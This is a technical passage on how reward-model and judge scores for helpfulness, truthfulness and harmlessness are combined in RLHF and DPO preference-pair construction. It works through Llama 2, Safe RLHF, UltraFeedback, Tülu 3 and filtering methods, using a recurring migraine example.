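Averaging several verdicts reduces the noise. *RAR^2* (2026) also drops a criterion for a group when the remaining noise is larger than the differences between the answers, unless the designer protects that criterion for normative reasons. Safety gates need this protection because most groups may contain only safe answers, so the gate often shows no difference between them.

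Meta used a related rule in *Llama 2* (2023), which trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The combined reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. The researchers then undid the logistic function that had produced these scores and standardized the results to balance them with the drift penalty.

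If we use the harmlessness scores in the migraine table as safety scores, the outcome depends entirely on the tag:

| Answer | Tagged prompt | Untagged prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The refusal scores highest when the prompt is tagged; otherwise the persuasive falsehood does. The answer with the dangerous dose also ties with the refusal on an untagged prompt, because the rule puts one answer's safety score on the same scale as another's helpfulness score.

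Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a commentary published soon after the release, asked what should happen when helpfulness is high and safety is low. The formula uses the safety score as the reward when that score is below 0.15, but if the prompt is untagged, an answer that scores 0.2 on safety and 0.9 on helpfulness still gets a reward of 0.9.

Meta reported that, on its safety test set, 89% of answers scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers were unsafe and these rates held, the rule would flag about 62 answers, 7 of them wrongly, and miss 45 unsafe ones. On untagged prompts, those 45 would receive their full helpfulness reward.

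Some recent methods still switch the reward rule by type of prompt. *Self-ReSET* (2026) rewards any safe answer to a harmful prompt, but rewards an answer to a benign prompt only if it is safe and not a refusal. This discourages needless refusals if the prompts are labeled correctly, which is hardest to do for dual-use prompts.

Meta is unusual in having published its exact formula. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the published documents for six model families from five companies and found that developers rarely specify which objective takes priority in a conflict.

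### Limits on averages: Safe RLHF

A designer can also set a limit on harm and make the policy as helpful as possible within it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators labelled each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, and ranked pairs separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The rankings taught the cost model which of two answers was more harmful, and the labels taught it to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Its zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, unlike the arbitrary zero of an ordinary reward model.

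Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The training objective is

( reward − λ × cost ) ÷ ( 1 + λ )

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is a weight that adjusts itself during training. It follows the rule

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

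where α sets the size of the steps. In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. Suppose the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit. Then

ln(new λ) = 0 + 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08

so λ rises to 1.083, and the share of the weight that goes to cost, λ ÷ (1 + λ), rises from 50% to 52%. If the average cost stayed at −1, λ would grow faster and faster, reaching about 4 after ten updates, when cost would have 80% of the weight. If the average cost were −5 instead, the first update would lower λ to 0.923 and give helpfulness more influence.

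The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts, according to human labels. After three rounds the figure was 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. From the second round, the researchers also added prompts that had exposed weaknesses in the model, so the multiplier wasn't the only cause of the improvement.

Safe RLHF tested the multiplier more directly by training with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the paper's own method when GPT-4 was the judge.

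At any moment, though, the policy is still training on a weighted sum, and each limit applies only to an average score. Suppose the migraine designer asks for the most helpful policy whose average truthfulness and average harmlessness are both at least 0.5. A policy that gives the persuasive falsehood 60% of the time and the dangerous dose 40% of the time meets both limits, averaging 0.54 for truthfulness and 0.52 for harmlessness. It also has the highest possible helpfulness, 0.9. The gate, with the same thresholds, would reject every answer this policy gives.

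*TAP* (2026) found a related problem with average rewards in agents that carry out tasks for users. Acting without checking first was harmless in most episodes and saved steps, but it caused harm in the risky ones, about 10% of the total. It still earned a higher reward on average, so GRPO trained the agents to check less often and they became less safe.

One remedy is to limit how often answers fail rather than limit their average score. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, count each violation as 1 and everything else as 0, so the average is the violation rate. If at most 1% of migraine answers may score below 0.5 on truthfulness, and at most 1% on harmlessness, the mixture of A and D is no longer allowed. The most helpful policy that meets both limits gives B 98% of the time. A rate is also easier to discuss with people outside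 the project than an average cost of −3.

Girgis and colleagues found a further problem with using multipliers in GRPO. If the designer combines the reward and the costs before standardization, GRPO divides the total by a standard deviation that depends on the multipliers. Raising one multiplier therefore changes the relative influence of the reward and every other cost. Standardizing each component first removes this side effect. It kept the policies closer to their limits in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, without reducing performance. They also note that GDPO, another variant of GRPO, can activate some rewards only after others reach a minimum.

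Other researchers have changed different parts of Safe RLHF:

- *The update.* *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* describes a simpler version for GRPO that adds a multiple of the shortfall to λ and never lets it go below zero. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original update to models that read images as well as text.
- *The guarantee.* *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to stay within its limit, and builds a method that aims to provide one.
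- *The training.* *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while it generates text. It also describes SafeDPO, which replaces the reinforcement-learning loop with supervised learning.

This kind of guarantee covers only the harms that the cost model measures, so a policy can meet the cost limit and still be unsafe in ways the model misses.

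### What each rule needs from the judge

The rules make different demands on the judge, and labelled answers can show whether a particular judge meets them.

| Rule | What the scores must provide | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A zero that means "unacceptable" | Whether people agree that answers scored near zero are unacceptable |
| Minimum | The same meaning for each level on every channel | Whether a 0.6 is about equally good on each channel |
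| Gate | A threshold that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones | How many bad answers pass and how many good ones fail |
| Constraint | An accurate average or violation rate, and a limit someone can defend | Whether the measured rate matches human labels on fresh answers |

Someone has to set the limit in the last row, because a judge can't supply it. They must decide whether to tolerate one dangerous answer in 100, or one in 10,000. Verifying a very low rate takes many labelled answers. If a policy gives no dangerous answers in 300 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

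A designer can use different rules for different harms. For the migraine question, a single dangerous dose can do serious damage, so harmlessness should have a gate if labelled answers show that the threshold catches nearly all such doses. A threshold that misses 45% of them, as Llama 2's did on Meta's test, wouldn't be good enough. Among the answers that pass, the product of truthfulness and helpfulness is 0.27 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.10 for C. Needless refusals do most of their harm when they are frequent, so a limit on the overall refusal rate suits them better than a penalty on each one.

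## Turning several scores into preferred and rejected answers

GRPO can train directly on the numbers these rules produce, but DPO needs preference pairs, so the designer has to use the scores to decide which of two answers is preferred.

### From ratings to pairs

Most recipes follow roughly the same steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt, often four, from the policy or from other models.
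2. Have the judge rate each answer on every quality.
3. Combine each answer's ratings into one number, or use one rating and ignore the rest.
4. Mark the answer with the highest number as chosen. For the rejected answer, take the lowest-scoring one or pick one of the others at random.
5. Drop ties, and perhaps also pairs whose scores are close.

The combining rule enters at step 3. If we pair the best migraine answer with the worst, three simple rules give three different results:

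| Rule | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three scores | C (refusal) | D (dangerous dose) |
| Product of the three scores | B (mostly accurate) | D (dangerous dose) |
| Helpfulness alone | A (persuasive, false) or D, tied | C (refusal) |

DPO makes the refusal more likely relative to the dangerous dose when answers are ranked by their mean score, and less likely relative to a falsehood or a dangerous dose when they are ranked by helpfulness alone. When they are ranked by the product of their scores, the pair doesn't include the refusal. A designer who averages the scores could therefore end up with a policy that refuses too often, without having decided that it should refuse.

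How the designer picks the rejected answer also matters. If the pick is random, B is paired with the refusal a third of the time under both the product and the mean. Under the product, B is the preferred answer in that pair, so the policy learns to prefer a mostly accurate answer to a refusal. Under the mean, the refusal is preferred. If the designer instead keeps every pair that isn't tied, the refusal wins three of five pairs under the mean and one of six under the product.

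Requiring a minimum score gap can also change which pairs are kept. The refusal's mean score is only 0.067 higher than the dangerous dose's, but DPO would treat this like any other win. With a minimum gap of 0.1, this prompt would produce no pairs under the mean, but would still produce B over D under the product, where the gap is 0.213.

### UltraFeedback and its overall score

UltraFeedback, a widely used open preference data set, has two kinds of score that often disagree about which answer is best. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *UltraFeedback*, took 63,967 prompts from six public data sets and had four models answer each one, drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool included models of different sizes from the same family, so that a family's writing style wouldn't reveal how good an answer was. GPT-4 then judged the answers in two ways:

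- *Ratings.* GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave its reasons. It saw all four answers to a prompt together.
- *Critique.* GPT-4 wrote advice on improving the answer and gave it one overall score out of 10. It saw each answer separately.

The researchers trained one reward model on the average of the four ratings and another on the overall score, adding the same outside data to both. Across four sets of human preferences, the first model picked the answer people preferred 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. Most of the gap came from one set, WebGPT (65.2% and 62.0%). Cui and colleagues suggested that separate ratings may be more precise, or that showing GPT-4 the answers together may have kept its scoring consistent.

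The common version for DPO nevertheless used the overall score. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a random pick from the other three the rejected one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, used this version to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a popular small chatbot of 2023.

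Staff at Argilla, a data-annotation company, sorted the pairs by the chosen answer's score and found that many at the top had an overall score of 10 but a damning critique. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), a bug report on GitHub, explained that some answers with the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with a high one such as 10. dvsrepo checked a few hundred chosen answers with a score of 10 and found that most were useless according to their critiques.

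To find the rest, a colleague ran the critiques through a program that classifies text as positive or negative. About 1,800 answers had a score of 10 and a clearly negative critique. This count is rough because the program made mistakes, such as rating a critique 99% positive when it included the complaint that the model had "provided no output". Among the 9,964 records nearest the top of the scale, the correlation between score and positive sentiment was −0.60, so higher scores tended to come with more negative critiques.

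Argilla estimated that about 2,000 examples were suspect and, while working on a correction, built new pairs from the average of the four ratings. *Introducing Notus* says that Argilla used the answer with the highest average as the chosen answer and a random answer with a lower average as the rejected one. This changed the chosen answer for about 30,000 of the 63,000 prompts.

The bug can't explain most of those changes. Even if correcting it had changed the chosen answer in all 2,000 suspect examples, that would account for only about 7% of the changes. The rest must come from other differences between the two kinds of score, including how the answers were shown to GPT-4, and probably from ties. An average of four whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can take only 17 values, so two answers will often tie for first place, and the choice between them is then arbitrary.

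Argilla trained Notus-7B on the new pairs, starting from the same pre-DPO model as Zephyr and following nearly the same recipe.

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (% of answers preferred to a reference model's) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| Average of seven academic benchmarks | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| TruthfulQA, one of the seven | 57.45 | 54.37 |

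Changing about half of the chosen answers barely affected the results. The TruthfulQA scores aren't reliable for either model, because UltraFeedback includes prompts from that benchmark. Without TruthfulQA, Notus's lead on the academic average grows from 0.7 points to 1.4. *Introducing Notus* also mentions small changes to the training configuration, although Argilla describes the data as the only difference between the models.

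The comparison also can't show whether averaging is a better rule, because Argilla changed the rule and removed the faulty scores at the same time. *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* doesn't settle whether the ratings would still do better if the overall scores were corrected. Cui and colleagues' reward models may also be affected if they were trained on overall scores that contained the error.

Other work suggests that scores on general benchmarks don't depend much on how researchers build the pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) rebuilt the UltraFeedback data set from the same prompts, using several methods of choosing which answers to compare. On a scale from 0 to 1, random selection raised the average of four benchmarks by 0.046, UltraFeedback's own method raised it by 0.036, and the original pairs raised it by 0.037. A designer who wants to know whether a rule has made the policy refuse more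 often would have to measure refusals directly.

Researchers still use several versions of UltraFeedback. Argilla later released one without the TruthfulQA prompts and another that keeps every rejected answer instead of picking one at random. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) still derives its labels from the 1-to-10 overall score. Before training on any version, a designer should check which score decided the chosen answer and read some of the pairs with the highest scores.

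The judging prompt is also used to test trained models. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on UltraFeedback and evaluates them with the same prompt that GPT-4 used to build the dataset. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but it can't reveal harms that both the labels and the test ignore.

### Re-scoring the labels for safety

UltraFeedback's four ratings don't include harmlessness. *Helpful or Safe?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether the binarized labels favour helpfulness over safety. Three reward models scored both answers in each of 500 randomly chosen pairs.

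| Scorer | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general reward model | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, using its normal weighted total | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM's safety head alone | 45.2% |

The safety head was trained on BeaverTails, a separate safety dataset. Its agreement was below the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.033). The researchers consider this consistent with labels that encode one trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal standard of quality.

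The gap between 74.6% and 45.2% is too large to be chance, and a difference in model strength can't explain it because both scores come from the same underlying model. The gap shows that ArmoRM's safety head ranks these answers differently from its weighted total, but not that the labels favor unsafe answers, for which the evidence is much weaker.

The below-chance result is fragile. The head matched 226 of the 500 labels, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to just under 50%. Three more matches would have raised the p-value above the usual 0.05 cut-off.

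It's also unclear what a safety head measures on harmless prompts. If two answers explain how to sort a list, neither is dangerous, and the head may respond to length or tone instead. Suppose that 80% of the pairs raise no safety issue and the head agrees with half of those labels. For overall agreement to be 45.2%, the head would have to agree with only 26% of the remaining labels, which would be strong evidence of a trade-off. But a head with a slight general preference for short or cautious answers could produce the same total without any trade-off. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need people to mark the pairs in which one answer is more dangerous, and report agreement on those pairs alone.

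ArmoRM's 74.6% agreement isn't independent confirmation of the labels, because ArmoRM was trained partly on UltraFeedback ratings. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) lists five ArmoRM outputs that correspond to UltraFeedback scores, including the overall score. Skywork was trained without UltraFeedback, so its 73.0% agreement is better evidence, though it still disagreed with the labels on 135 of the 500 pairs. Some disagreement is expected, because the rejected answer is a random pick and may be almost as good as the chosen one.

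*Helpful or Safe?* attributes the trade-off to collapsing the four ratings into one verdict. But keeping them separate wouldn't solve the problem, because none of them measures harm and no combining rule can make up for a missing score. If we leave harmlessness out of the migraine example, the averages of truthfulness and helpfulness are 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B, 0.55 for C and 0.90 for D. Pairing the best answer with the worst then makes the dangerous dose (D) preferred and the refusal (C) rejected, the reverse of the pair from all three scores.

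### Tülu 3's averaged ratings

The Allen Institute for AI adopted Argilla's averaging for its open model family, Tülu 3 (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The team sampled four answers per prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They averaged each answer's ratings, chose the answer with the highest average and rejected a random one with a lower average. They also reused UltraFeedback prompts but generated new answers and labels for them.

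Their experiments suggest where a designer's effort is best spent:

- *More pairs per prompt didn't help.* Using all six possible pairs from UltraFeedback's four answers increased the data from 64,000 pairs to 383,000. Average performance stayed about the same, and a few benchmarks got slightly worse. Adding new prompts did help.
- *The policy's own answers helped.* Performance improved when some pairs included an answer from the model that DPO was about to train.
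- *The choice of judge mattered little.* Five judges labelled the same 10,000 prompts, and the resulting policies averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 on the benchmarks.

Their best mixture of pairs beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points on the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than it.

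The four ratings still left out harmlessness. During DPO, the largest model (405 billion parameters) fell from 87.7 to 85.5 in average safety score, while its average on the other benchmarks rose from 76.3 to 79.0. One would expect this from pairs that reward helpfulness and ignore harm, but the drop in safety is small. The score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, fell further, from 63.4 to 59.9. Safety then recovered to 86.7 in the final stage, which rewarded only verifiably correct answers, so a change of a point or two may not be strong evidence about the preference data.

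One part of the Tülu 3 data avoids combining scores. For nearly 20,000 pairs about following precise instructions, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints. The answer to the rewritten prompt broke the original constraint, so it became the rejected answer to the original prompt. For the migraine question, the designer could similarly take a sound answer, change only the dose to a dangerous one and use the altered version as the rejected answer, without having to weigh harmlessness against anything else.

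### LLM-jp-4's two judges

In *LLM-jp-4*, from the Japanese open-model project LLM-jp, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) use the source of each prompt to choose which judge scores the answers, and never combine a helpfulness score with a safety score. DeepSeek similarly sorted its queries into helpfulness and safety sets.

For each prompt, the researchers had the model they were about to train with DPO write four answers. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored the answers using one of two scoring prompts, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

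| | Most sources | One safety collection |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | Helpfulness, 1 to 10 | Safety, 1 to 5 |
| Chosen answer must score | More than 6 | More than 3 |
| Gap must be at least | 2 | 1 |

If no answer reaches the minimum score, the prompt produces no pair, so the best of four bad answers never becomes the chosen one.

The researchers also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy wouldn't just learn to write longer answers. Lambert and colleagues instead adjusted for length in the loss function, dividing each answer's log-ratio, m(y) in the DPO formula, by the number of tokens in the answer.

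The safety scale itself combines two criteria, putting safety first and using usefulness to rank safe answers. Any safety violation limits an answer to 1 or 2. A safe answer that isn't useful gets 3, and only answers that are safe and reasonably good get 4 or 5. A bare refusal scores 3, so it can never be the chosen answer, but it can be the rejected one when a better safe answer exists. The scale therefore discourages both dangerous answers and needless refusals.

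But this scale decided less than 1% of the pairs for each model. The safety collection supplied 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1,327 of the 144,131 for the larger one. On a Japanese safety test scored from 1 to 5, the finished models got about 3.7, compared with 3.55 for the similar-sized gpt-oss-20b and 4.00 for GPT-4o. Those scores reflect all the training, including earlier fine-tuning on safety examples, so they don't isolate the effect of the pairs.

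Sorting by source works if the source reliably indicates which quality matters, and the migraine question shows how that can fail. The scores below are made up but are consistent with the instructions in the two judging prompts.

| Answer | Helpfulness judge | Safety judge |
|---|---|---|
| A (persuasive, false) | 5 | 2 |
| B (mostly accurate) | 7 | 4 |
| C (refusal) | 2 | 3 |
| D (dangerous dose) | 9 | 1 |

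If the question comes from the safety collection, the pair is B over D. If it comes from an ordinary chat collection, the pair is D over C, and the policy learns to give the dangerous dose instead of refusing. Both pairs pass the score and gap requirements. Running both judges on every answer would roughly double the compute needed for judging, but it would expose the conflict before training.

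## Filtering training data when the scores disagree

Some preference labels will be doubtful however a designer builds the pairs. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used an independent reward model to score both answers in every pair in five open data sets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 pairs, the model gave the chosen answer the higher score only 70–80% of the time.

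Discarding pairs whose scores disagree often improves the trained model and reduces computing time. Scores can disagree because a label is wrong, or because the answer that is better on one quality really is worse on another, as happens throughout the migraine example. A filter based only on disagreement removes both kinds of pair.

### Preference divergence

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, built a filter on disagreement between qualities. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who trained reward heads on pairs and ratings together.) Each of their pairs has a label for one quality only, such as "B is more truthful than A". The *preference divergence* of a pair is

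PD = −(sum of the chosen answer's leads on all the other qualities)

where a lead is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. If PD is negative, the other qualities on balance favour the same answer as the label. If it is positive, they favour the rejected one. The filter keeps the pairs with the most negative values.

The formula comes from extending DPO to several rewards. Suppose the policy should maximize the average of κ rewards. The reasoning behind DPO then makes κ × β × [m(chosen) − m(rejected)] equal to the chosen answer's total lead across all the qualities. The label concerns only one of them, so the other leads have to come off, which gives

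loss = −log σ( κ × β × [m(chosen) − m(rejected)] + PD )

A positive PD lowers the loss, so the pair has less influence on the policy, while a negative PD increases the pair's influence. Training on this loss directly requires a reward for every quality on every pair, and any error in those rewards affects the update. Zhang and colleagues therefore use PD to choose pairs in advance and run ordinary DPO on those pairs. They prove that keeping the pairs with the most negative PD minimizes an upper and a lower bound on the loss, provided that the policy separates the answers in the pairs it trained on sufficiently better than those in the other pairs. Minimizing both bounds doesn't guarantee the lowest loss.

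Because each pair has only one label, the leads on the other qualities have to be estimated. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 30% of the pairs to predict each quality, rescaled the predicted leads to run from −1 to 1, and added them up. They also had to correct for length, because the filter otherwise tended to pick pairs whose chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one.

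### The UltraFeedback test

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback's four ratings to make 63,452 pairs, each matching a prompt's highest-rated answer with a random other one. They then labelled one answer in each pair as preferred, using one of the four ratings chosen at random. By changing how often they used each rating, they produced versions in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels conflicted with the overall preference.

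The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Training data | Share of pairs used | Win rate, 10% conflict | Win rate, 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0% | 7.08 | 7.08 |
| Labels from the overall score | 100% | 14.35 | 14.35 |
| Labels from the average rating | 100% | 16.63 | 16.63 |
| Single-quality labels, conflicts included | 100% | 15.18 | 13.40 |
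| The same labels, with PD in the loss | 100% | 19.42 | 15.43 |
| A random selection | 30% | 14.72 | 13.17 |
| The most negative PD | 30% | 21.00 | 20.40 |

The first two kinds of label don't depend on the conflict level, so their figures are the same at every level. The filter's lead over the full set of single-quality labels grows from 5.8 to 7.0 points as the labels get worse, and is more than 5 points at 20% conflict. Selection and training together took 18.6 GPU hours, versus 33.6 for training on everything. Qwen2.5-7B also improved, from 9.33 with all the pairs to 13.81 with the selected ones.

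Most of the gain comes from removing doubtful labels, though, and doesn't depend on looking at the qualities separately. A rival filter used a single reward model, trained on all the pairs, to identify doubtful labels. It scored 19.64, achieving 4.5 points of the 5.8-point gain. Looking at the qualities separately added 1.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the opposite selection, keeping the pairs with the most positive PD. The resulting model did about as badly as the starting model in head-to-head comparisons on other prompts when they kept 30% of the pairs, and worse when they kept 20%. They conclude that such pairs harm learning and that designers should discard them.

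### Which migraine pairs survive

Comparing each pair of the four migraine answers once per quality gives 17 comparisons, excluding the tie between A and D on helpfulness. B beats A on truthfulness but trails by 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, so the truthfulness comparison has a PD of +0.4. Only one of the 17 comparisons has a negative PD. Keeping the best 30% leaves five.

| Comparison and deciding quality | PD | Kept? |
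|---|---|---|
| C over D, truthfulness | −0.1 | Yes |
| A over B, harmlessness | +0.1 | Yes |
| C over A, harmlessness | +0.1 | Yes |
| C over B, truthfulness | +0.2 | Yes |
| C over B, harmlessness | +0.2 | Yes |
| B over A, truthfulness | +0.4 | No |
| B over D, harmlessness | +0.5 | No |
| B over C, helpfulness | +0.6 | No |
| C over D, harmlessness | +0.7 | No |
| D over C, helpfulness | +1.0 | No |

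The other seven score between +0.3 and +0.9, so the filter removes them too. It is right to remove D over C, because that comparison would teach the policy to give a dangerous dose instead of refusing. But it also removes all three comparisons that B wins. Four of the five remaining comparisons favour the refusal, and the fifth favours a persuasive falsehood over a mostly accurate answer. A consensus filter can therefore discard the pairs that teach a policy to balance one quality against another.

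C over D appears twice in the table because PD excludes the lead on the deciding quality. The filter removes the pair when harmlessness decides, although the refusal leads by 0.9 on that quality, the widest lead in the example, and keeps it when truthfulness decides, where the refusal leads by only 0.1. In data with one label per pair, whether the filter kept this pair would depend on which quality someone happened to ask about.

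Using PD in the loss is less drastic than filtering. At the start of training, C over D labelled for harmlessness would still have 63% of the weight of the same pair labelled for truthfulness, whereas the filter removes it entirely.

A real filter also ranks pairs from all prompts together. A pair with one excellent answer and one muddled answer could easily score −1.5, so if such pairs are common enough, the filter will remove every pair for the migraine question.

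### Bad labels or real trade-offs

Zhang and colleagues answer this objection by attributing conflicts mainly to poor data, not to an inherent trade-off between the qualities. They define a conflict as a label on one quality that contradicts the overall preference. Their explanation is reasonable for UltraFeedback's four ratings. If GPT-4 rates an answer above its alternative on honesty but below it on the other three, the honesty rating may well be a mistake. But none of the four ratings covers harmlessness, so these labels can't capture conflicts between harmlessness and other qualities, which worry designers most.

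However, the filter also removes labels that this definition doesn't cover. If the overall preference is the average of the three migraine scores, it ranks C above D, so labelling C as the more harmless answer agrees with it. That label's PD is still among the highest in the example.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the filter on writing sales scripts for presenters on Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service, where a trade-off seems more likely. The four qualities were truthfulness, relevance, expressiveness and linguistic style, which the researchers describe as compatible. On a scale where 1.00 means parity with the starting model, training on the selected half of the pairs scored 1.53, compared with 1.33 for all the pairs and 1.32 for a random half. A sales script can become more expressive by exaggerating, and a single overall score doesn't show whether that happened here.

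The public tests have the same gap. AlpacaEval 2 measures overall preference, and in the head-to-head comparisons a judge considered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail before giving each answer one score. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure truthfulness or harmlessness separately after training. Their results are good evidence that filtering leads to answers a judge prefers, but truthfulness or harmlessness could have fallen without affecting those results much.

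Adding a truthfulness benchmark wouldn't necessarily resolve the question. When Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama model on code-only preference pairs, its TruthfulQA score rose from 46.8 to 56.2, close to the 56.8 it reached with the broad Tülu 3 mixture. It's hard to see how preferences about code would make a model more truthful about common myths, and a Qwen model trained on the same pairs gained only half a point.

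Agreement between scores is also weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because a halo effect makes scores agree. The risk of this effect is greater here because the same model predicted all the leads, with a different system prompt for each quality.

Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering on a single signal was not enough. They selected the data for their mixture, UltraMix, using prompt quality, task type and reward model scores together. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, mathematics and code, but not harm.

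Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that equal weighting is a limitation. They suggest weighting the qualities differently or improving the worst one. As a simpler safeguard, the migraine designer could set aside every pair with a harmlessness gap above, say, 0.5 before running the filter, and have people check the labels instead of deleting the pairs.

### Rewriting prompts that exercise one quality

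A filter can only select from existing pairs. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that many conflicts start with the prompt. A plainly harmful request tests whether the policy is safe but leaves little room for a safe answer to be helpful, while an ordinary request tests helpfulness but does little to test safety.

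The researchers first checked whether sampling more answers would help. For each prompt, they sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers and paired the best safe answer with the worst unsafe one. A Llama-3 model trained on both kinds of prompt together was harmless more than 99% of the time in all three cases, but its helpfulness win rate stayed at 53–54%. Training on helpfulness pairs alone gave a 68% win rate, but the model was harmless only 30% of the time. For the purely harmful requests, over 30% of the sampled answers got the lowest helpfulness score at every sample size.

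Part of this ceiling comes from the scoring. Huang and colleagues told their helpfulness judge to ignore whether content was illegal or dangerous, so a refusal could hardly earn a good score. OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards indirect help, which could raise the ceiling without changing the prompt.

Their own solution, MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), rewrites the prompts:

1. Find safety prompts on which the policy's answers average below 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness.
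2. Join each one to a random ordinary request, and have a language model write four natural-sounding versions of the combination.
3. Sample eight answers to each version from the policy. A safety classifier marks them safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores their general quality.
4. Drop any version whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest, keep the one with the widest gap between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe answer.
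5. Use those two answers as the chosen and rejected ones.

For example, a user might ask how to keep a diary of migraine triggers and, in passing, how much of a supplement would make a colleague ill. A good answer explains the diary and declines the second question, so it can beat an unsafe answer on both safety and helpfulness.

Huang and colleagues' final pairs would therefore often pass a divergence filter. MORA makes the scores agree by changing the question, so dangerous subjects stay in the training data.

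Huang and colleagues replaced the pure safety data in the training mixture with 5,856 of these pairs. The table shows results for Llama-3 trained on the three qualities one after another, using UltraFeedback for helpfulness and truthfulness. OrthAlign, the strongest competing method, restricts the updates for different qualities to directions that don't interfere with each other.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness win rate | TruthfulQA |
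|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
| Plain DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| MORA | 99.7 | 76.6 | 72.5 |

In joint training on helpfulness and harmlessness, MORA scored 96.5 for harmlessness and 79.1 for helpfulness, while the best competing data-selection method scored 94.0 and 70.1. MORA's two scores average 87.8, not the 86.67 printed in the paper. The helpfulness gain did not appear in every test. In the sequential test with HelpSteer2 in place of UltraFeedback, MORA scored 72.5 and plain DPO scored 72.9.

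The harmlessness figures need some discounting. The same classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, chose the training answers and scored the test, so the policy may have partly learned what that classifier accepts. The competing methods also used existing answers from earlier projects, while MORA sampled new ones and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. In the experiments without rewriting, sampling and ranking alone brought harmlessness to between 97.5% and 99.8%.

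The helpfulness gain is better evidence for rewriting, but the comparison isn't exact because those earlier runs used HelpSteer2. A run with 5,856 unrewritten prompts, sampled and ranked the same way, would show whether rewriting helps. So would a test on requests that mix the two intentions, since each of the three benchmarks measures only one quality.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Even with good prompts, a designer has to decide which answers to send to the judge. *Active selection* uses a model's current estimates to pick the comparisons that seem most worth labelling. Two papers published a month apart in 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about it.

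*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports large benefits from two new methods for selecting pairs of answers with a wide gap in quality. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families each write an answer, and a reward model predicts the quality of each answer and the uncertainty of that prediction. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. DRTS draws a random plausible score for every answer and picks the answers with the highest and lowest scores.

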